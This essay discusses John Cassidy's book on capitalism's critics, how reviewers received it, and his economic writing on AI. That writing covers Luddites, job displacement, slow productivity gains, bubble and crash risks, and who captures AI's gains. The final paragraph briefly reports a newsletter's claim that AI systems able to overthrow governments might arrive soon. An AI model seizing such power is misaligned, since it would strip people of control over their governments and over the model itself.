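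The Polish economist Michał Kalecki doubted that the bargain could last. He argued in the 1940s that employers would turn against full employment, because workers who do not fear losing their jobs are harder to control. Cassidy thinks the 1970s largely proved him right. He traces that decade's inflation mainly to a struggle over shares of income. If workers win higher wages and firms raise prices to protect their profits, the workers will soon need another pay rise. This explanation leaves out the 1973–74 jump in oil prices, which would have caused trouble under almost any system.

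Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan then strengthened the rights of owners and weakened unions. Cassidy uses "hypercapitalism" for the deregulated, globalised economy that followed, which most writers call neoliberal. He told WNYC's *The Long History of Critiquing Capitalism* that American wages grew very little from the 1970s to about 2015. Coclanis points out that extreme poverty fell greatly in the rest of the world during the same era. Together, these trends help explain why the revolt came from voters in rich countries.

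Surowiecki pointed out that American wages have grown since about 2015, especially for the lower paid, yet people are still unhappy with the system. Cassidy answered that one good decade does not make up for several poor ones, and that young people in cities like New York cannot afford to buy a home. He sees the years since 2016 as an interregnum, in which the old model has lost its authority and nothing has replaced it. Possible replacements include Trump's economic nationalism, Chinese state capitalism and degrowth.

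### The double movement

Cassidy explains these swings with Karl Polanyi's idea of the "double movement". In the first movement, governments try to create a free market in everything, including labour, land and money. Polanyi called these three "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them to sell. Labour can't be stored like unsold cloth, because a worker without a job still has to eat. The market therefore causes so much hardship and disruption that people organise to protect themselves, which is the second movement.

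Polanyi thought the great mistake of the 1920s was trying to restore the nineteenth-century free-market order, with currencies tied to gold. The attempt ended in depression, and in the 1930s he believed that only socialism or fascism could follow. Roosevelt's New Deal and Britain's post-war Labour government later made him more hopeful. Cassidy thinks the attempt to build a global free market after the Cold War was another first movement, and that the rise of Trump and the European far right is part of the reaction to it.

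The theory is better at predicting that a reaction will come than what kind it will be. The New Deal and Nazism both count as reactions, so almost anything that follows a slump would seem to confirm the theory. Cassidy does not treat it as "complete gospel", and he admits he was surprised that the 2008 crisis pushed politics to the right. He explains that the rescue worked too well. The Depression lasted a decade, but by 2010 markets had recovered and support for major reform had faded.

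Cassidy told Surowiecki that the critics mattered "on the margin", and that political movements and material conditions drive the big changes. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck, Germany's conservative chancellor, introduced social insurance to take support away from a fast-growing socialist party. The socialists' ideas mattered then because so many voters supported them. Cassidy also likes Friedman's remark that the job of thinkers is to keep ideas alive until there is a chance to use them, as Friedman did for decades.

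### Reforming capitalism

Cassidy calls himself a centre-left critic of capitalism and an "old Keynesian". He told Parramore about a distinction that Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to Joe Biden, drew between critics of baseball, who love the game and want better rules, and critics of zoos, who think zoos should not exist. Keynes was a baseball critic, while Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary whom right-wing militiamen murdered in 1919, was a zoo critic. Cassidy is in the first group, though he gives the second a good deal of space.

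Cassidy is sympathetic to more radical alternatives but doubtful about them. J. C. Kumarappa, an economist who worked with Gandhi, wanted the state to control utilities and heavy industry, and largely self-sufficient villages to produce most other things. Cassidy thinks such plans fail partly because large firms are more efficient, and partly because people like the idea of a small commune more than they would like living in one.

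His own proposals are less dramatic. They include full employment, wage boards to set pay in particular industries, minimum wages that vary with local living costs, tougher action against monopolies, and perhaps a global wealth tax. He admits that the politics are harder than the economics. The unions that built the last social bargain are now weak, much of the old working class has moved to the right, and taxing capital or cutting emissions requires countries to cooperate.

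Madeleine Baker's review for The Nation, *How Capitalism Survives* (2025), finds this too timid. She points out that Polanyi was a socialist who hoped to get beyond capitalism, while Cassidy seems to expect reform and reaction to alternate for ever. Cassidy also likes a proposal by the economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin for "shrinking capitalism" by creating more workplaces that are not ordinary hierarchical firms. Baker objects that capitalism shapes the whole of society, so it can change but not shrink. By Cassidy's definition it can shrink, since a public hospital does not produce for profit and a country can build more of them. But she is right to be wary of the gig economy, one of the proposal's examples, which companies like Uber have turned into a new way to make money from workers.

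### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers admired the explanations. Pratinav Anil wrote in The Guardian that the book was the best primer on left-wing economic thinkers he had read, according to Book Marks, a site that collects reviews. DeLong already knew a great deal about the subject, but wrote in *FIRST DRAFT* (2025) that the book introduced him to several thinkers he ought to have known. Open Letters Review's *Capitalism and Its Critics by John Cassidy* comes close to calling the book "a six-hundred-page broken record", but even it praises the clear language.

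Reviewers on the right mostly complained of bias. Coclanis thinks Cassidy never properly sets out the case for capitalism, which makes it harder to see what its critics were arguing against. He notes that Léon Walras and William Stanley Jevons, two founders of modern economics, get one mention each. Cassidy didn't have to give the critics' opponents equal space, but he also wanted to write a history of capitalism, so he needed to say more about why it has done so well.

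Reviewers on the left wanted a conclusion. Mason thought Cassidy still seemed undecided, after more than 500 pages, about whether capitalism destroys itself or survives. Jones, in *Lessons for the Left?*, wanted a framework for judging why so many of the critics had failed. Yuan Yi Zhu of The Times enjoyed the chapters but found it "sometimes harder to say how they fit together". Penguin, the British publisher, quotes only Zhu's praise.

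Cassidy has conceded some of this. He told Surowiecki that he should have included more conservatives. The main one in the book is Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist, who hated what factories did to workers but did not believe in democracy. Near the end Cassidy also discusses Oren Cass and American Compass, a conservative group that wants more government direction of the economy. When Keen asked about other omissions, Cassidy named the sociologist Max Weber, the anarchist Emma Goldman and John Kenneth Galbraith. He said he had tended to leave out philosophers and sociologists because he knows more about economics, but Galbraith was an economist.

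Cassidy is less apologetic about avoiding predictions. In the last chapter he cites the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who thinks capitalism's problems are now too large to solve. DeLong thought Cassidy nearly agreed before pulling back. DeLong warned that people could easily have made the same mistake in the 1930s and did make it in the 1970s, when a new form of capitalism was already growing around them. Cassidy told EconoFact that he was "very wary" of long-term predictions. He thinks politics has saved capitalism before by adapting to each crisis, and could do so again as long as democracy survives.

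## How did he come to write about AI, and what has he argued?

Cassidy came to AI through writing history. When he began *Capitalism and Its Critics*, AI was "still just an idea", he told EconoFact in April 2026, so it wasn't his reason for studying the Luddites. By May 2024, a year before the book came out, AI was part of the book's marketing. Macmillan's listing gave the subtitle as *From the East India Company to AI* and described the Luddites as rebels against "early factory automation".

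The New Yorker published his essay on the Luddites, "How to Survive the A.I. Revolution", in April 2025. He has written about AI regularly since then, and told The UnPopulist that AI and Trump's economics are "the two huge subjects of our day". In April 2026 Alternative Radio recorded his talk "AI & the Crisis of Capitalism".

Cassidy doesn't claim to understand the technology. He told Keen On America that he relies on people who know the systems well and on economists who have studied them, and he named Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, all of MIT. He said they had been fairly optimistic five or six years earlier that AI would raise productivity and eventually wages, but by 2025 they worried that companies were rushing out systems to replace people. These economists are eminent but not neutral, and Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 1 per cent to American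 productivity over ten years, far below most forecasts.

The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, has a business interest in AI through an August 2024 deal that lets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, display material from its magazines. Cassidy has continued to criticize OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. In Laura Flanders & Friends' *The Data Center Revolt* (2026), a television discussion, he said that Altman and Elon Musk talk about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but "never volunteered to pay wealth taxes" to finance it.

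### The logic of the Luddites

When Cassidy was growing up in Leeds, "Luddite" was an insult for somebody too backward to accept progress. He gave his chapter on the Luddites a deliberately provocative title, "The Logic of the Luddites". They were skilled textile workers who had learned their trades under laws, some of them Elizabethan, that required apprenticeships and restricted competition. Factory owners ignored these laws and used new machines to make cloth more cheaply. Parliament, where most of the northern textile towns had no MPs, put the owners' property rights first and refused to enforce the laws. Cassidy told EconoFact that it was "perfectly logical" for workers in that position to oppose the technology.

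Cassidy treats two different groups of workers as one. His account fits the croppers well, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, because a shearing frame did their whole job. It fits the handloom weavers, his best-known example, less well. Britain had only a few thousand power looms when the Luddites were active, and the number of handloom weavers kept growing until about 1820. The official reports he often cites of weavers starving in their cottages date from the 1820s and 1830s. The weavers' pay fell long before most of their jobs disappeared, partly because cheap machine-spun yarn had drawn so many people into the trade. If AI follows that pattern, unemployment could stay low for years while people in the affected occupations earn less and less.

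Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, focuses more on employers. In Bateman and Merchant's podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he treats AI as the latest round of an old power struggle in which bosses use technology to deskill and destabilise workers. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) also stresses control. On this view, an AI system can hurt workers even if it doesn't do their jobs well, as long as it gives their employer a credible threat.

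Cassidy thinks the main difference today is that workers can vote. He told EconoFact in December 2025 that he could easily see a presidential candidate making control of AI a cause in 2028. By April he was pointing to Bernie Sanders on the left and the Republican senator Josh Hawley on the right as signs of an alliance. But American factory workers could also vote when Chinese imports destroyed much of their industry in the "China shock" of the 2000s, and they received very little compensation. Their political revolt came years later, and Cassidy partly traces Trump's rise to the shock.

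Cassidy told Laura Flanders & Friends in January 2026 that opposition to AI had begun with local protests against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, in Republican areas as well as Democratic ones. He had expected it to begin when people lost their jobs, and he thinks the technology companies were surprised too. Faiz Shakir, who managed Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, gave a plausible reason on the same programme: a car factory brings a town permanent jobs, while a data centre needs few workers once it is built and can push up electricity prices.

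Cassidy still thinks the larger revolt, if it comes, could be about work. He said the Luddites of the future could be doctors, lawyers and computer programmers.

### Helping workers or replacing them

Whether that happens depends on how much of the work AI can do by itself and how much demand grows for what it helps produce. Suppose a firm's ten translators produce 100 pages a day, and an AI system lets each of them work twice as fast. If customers still want 100 pages, five translators lose their jobs. If lower prices lead customers to order 300 pages, the firm needs fifteen translators. But if the system can eventually work without a translator, extra orders won't preserve any of these jobs.

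Cassidy fears the last case. In March 2026 he wrote a column about one way to avoid it, according to MIT's *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), a notice from the research centre that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson direct. The three economists want companies to build AI that makes people's skills more valuable. For example, an electrician with a good diagnostic tool could do repairs that used to need a specialist.

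They had made a similar case in a 2023 policy memo, arguing that the American tax system favours machines. If a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 a year, payroll tax raises the employer's bill for the worker to about $53,800, which gives the employer a reason to choose the machine even if it is no better. They proposed taxing the two more equally and publicly funding research into tools that assist workers.

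The tax proposal is the stronger of the two because it doesn't require officials to judge which inventions are good for workers, which is hard to do in advance. The tool that helps the electrician may put the specialist out of work, and an employer can buy software to help its staff and later use it to manage with fewer of them.

In April 2026 Cassidy told EconoFact that he doubted AI would cause "massive, massive job displacement", but thought the displacement would certainly be significant. He gave no number or date, so the forecast is hard to test. He also said that care workers, electricians and car mechanics might fare better than lawyers and journalists, because robots have advanced less than software.

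He is sometimes careless with other people's forecasts. He told The UnPopulist that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects half of all white-collar occupations to disappear in a very short period. Amodei's well-known warning, from May 2025, concerned half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, over one to five years. Most white-collar workers are not in entry-level jobs.

Some in the industry have since softened their predictions. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes for The New Yorker, notes that Altman has said he was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Amodei now talks about AI replacing large parts of jobs rather than whole ones. That could still lead to layoffs, because an employer whose staff each have half as much to do may keep only half of them.

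Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chip maker Nvidia, has a better argument, though he had a financial interest in making it because Nvidia sells chips for AI. He notes that hospitals still wanted more radiologists after AI became good at reading medical scans, because reading scans is only one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease. But radiology is a favourable example, since hospitals generally still need a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

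### Why the profits might come late

In "The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History", published on August 25, 2025, Cassidy asked why so few companies had benefited from their spending on AI. He cited a study from Project NANDA, a group linked to MIT's Media Lab, which reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

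The figure is weaker than it looks. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, so their sample was not random. They looked for a measurable effect on profits within months, which would miss a tool that saved time without affecting profits. They also found that employees at about 90 per cent of companies were using chatbots for work on their own initiative. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, so it had some interest in finding that existing products fell short.

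Cassidy had a better reason than the survey to expect a delay, which is that general-purpose technologies tend to pay off slowly. Economists often put AI in this group, meaning that it can change most industries once complementary skills and equipment exist. James Watt's improved steam engine went on sale in 1776, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam did little for British productivity until well into the nineteenth century. Early engines used a lot of coal, and many factories already had cheap water power. The gains from electricity were slow too. Factory owners at first used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

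The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern a productivity J curve, because measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J on a graph. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganising the business around AI, and output drops to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics do not count the reorganisation as output. Three years later the same 100 people produce $12 million of goods a year, and productivity is 20 per cent higher than at the start.

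This could explain why useful technology loses money at first. But useless technology does too, so a company can't tell from early losses whether gains will follow.

Cassidy's 2025 evidence quickly became out of date. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous August, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Businesses provided 80 per cent of it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that 95 per cent of them were getting nothing, although in a boom some firms will pay for fear of falling behind. Anthropic was still not aiming to break even until 2028.

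There is less sign of AI in the economy as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This is respectable growth, but near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. AI companies are now selling a great deal, but the productivity gains that would justify their customers' spending have yet to show up clearly.

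### Is it another bubble?

Cassidy told Keen On America in May 2025 that he thought AI was, financially, "just the latest mania", with the same Wall Street hype, fear of missing out and adoring press coverage as the internet boom. He found the technology itself "bigger, scarier". Both can be true because, as Cassidy sees it, shorter booms and busts occur within Kondratiev's long waves, so investors can lose their money on an invention that changes the world.

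By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and OpenAI $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune compared the rush of listings with the dot-com peak. Anthropic listed on November 19, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

At $965 billion, Anthropic was worth about 20 times its annual revenue. Priceline, the ticket seller described in *Dot.con*, was worth about 280 times its previous year's sales after one day of trading. Anthropic's valuation looks much more sensible on this measure, but it still depends on large profits that the company has not yet made.

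The harm a crash does depends heavily on who has borrowed. Cassidy said that the end of the dot-com boom had little long-term effect on the economy, because people mostly lost "fake money" they thought they had made. In October 2025 he wrote about a worse precedent in his column "The A.I. Boom and the Spectre of 1929". Many investors in the 1920s had put down as little as a tenth of the price of their shares and borrowed the rest, so a 10 per cent fall wiped them out. Their brokers then sold the shares, which pushed prices down further.

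The crash of 1873 may be the closest parallel to AI, because it followed a boom in building railways, which were expensive but useful. Jay Cooke's bank failed after it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. Other banks and railways then failed too, and the American economy shrank for more than five years. The track survived, and the country got a great deal of use out of it. Data centres may be less useful after a crash, because their chips go out of date much faster than railway track.

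AI companies first paid for their data centres largely out of profits from other businesses, but they have begun to borrow more. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with Blue Owl, a private lender, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. In April 2026 Cassidy told EconoFact that he saw signs of trouble in private credit, loans made by investment funds rather than banks. Hidden debts and loans valued by formula instead of market price reminded him of the 2000s. He was talking about private credit in general, but his warning applies to deals like Meta's.

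Cassidy usually discusses the AI bubble and AI's threat to jobs as separate dangers, but a crash could make the job losses worse. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites research on past recessions which suggests that they speed up automation. Firms that lay people off in a slump may buy software when business recovers instead of rehiring them.

Other writers are less sure that there is a bubble. Joshua Rothman, Cassidy's colleague at The New Yorker, has questioned the analogy. Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, called himself "surprisingly uncertain" in *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation recorded that November. Jared Bernstein, the former Biden adviser, told him that it was probably a bubble but that AI was also likely to raise productivity significantly, which is close to Cassidy's position.

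### Who would get the money?

If AI replaces workers, the money that used to pay them will go to the owners of the technology. Cassidy worries that this would further reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay.

Cassidy's figures for labour's falling share of income need correcting. In the transcript of the April 2026 EconoFact session, he describes a big shift "from capital to labor" over 20 years, from about 65 per cent of GDP to below 50. He must have meant from labour to capital, since he then imagines the figure falling to 40 or even 30 per cent. He also seems to have mixed two measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at a little under 65 per cent around 2000 and about 54 per cent in late 2025. Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income were about 55 per cent in the mid-2000s and 49.6 per cent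 in the third quarter of 2026. The fall is therefore roughly five to ten percentage points, rather than fifteen. Much of it happened before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the main cause.

Cassidy wrote about the promise of AI "abundance" in a January 2026 column. He told The UnPopulist that even strictly orthodox economists were starting to see distribution as a central question. One economist he had written about, he said, wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public. Cassidy's model is Norway, which invests its oil money this way. But Norway's government controlled the oil from the start, while an American fund would have to buy its shares or take them as a form of tax.

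It would also have to be very large. If the government had owned a tenth of Anthropic at its June 2026 valuation and paid out 4 per cent of the stake's value each year, every American would have received about $11 a year. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would give people far more, but it would cost more than $3 trillion a year, over half of what the federal government now collects. Either plan becomes much easier if AI makes the economy far richer, and that is also when people would need the money most.

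Cassidy thinks businesses have their own reason to share the money from AI. He asked The UnPopulist who would buy all the goods and services if machines did the work, and said that "somebody's going to need to fill all the Delta seats down to the Caribbean". The idea goes back to John Hobson, a British critic of imperialism who argued in the late nineteenth century that workers earned too little to buy what industry could produce. The argument is incomplete, since the owners of AI companies could spend the money themselves or invest it in more machines and data centres, which might keep the economy growing even if workers bought less.

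He relies on democratic politics to deal with the problem, as he does for capitalism's other crises. If most income went to the owners of capital, he told EconoFact, voters would force governments to spread some of it around. The result would be closer to managed capitalism. This is probably his most hopeful argument about AI, but he has also raised an objection to it. He told The UnPopulist that the big technology companies already use their money "to basically buy parts of the political system". They would have far more to spend if AI succeeded.

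Cassidy's worries about AI are almost entirely economic. In 2026 he discussed AI at length with EconoFact and The UnPopulist without raising the possibility that people could lose control of it. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year. Cassidy's remedies all depend on a government that can still tax AI companies and regulate what they build.
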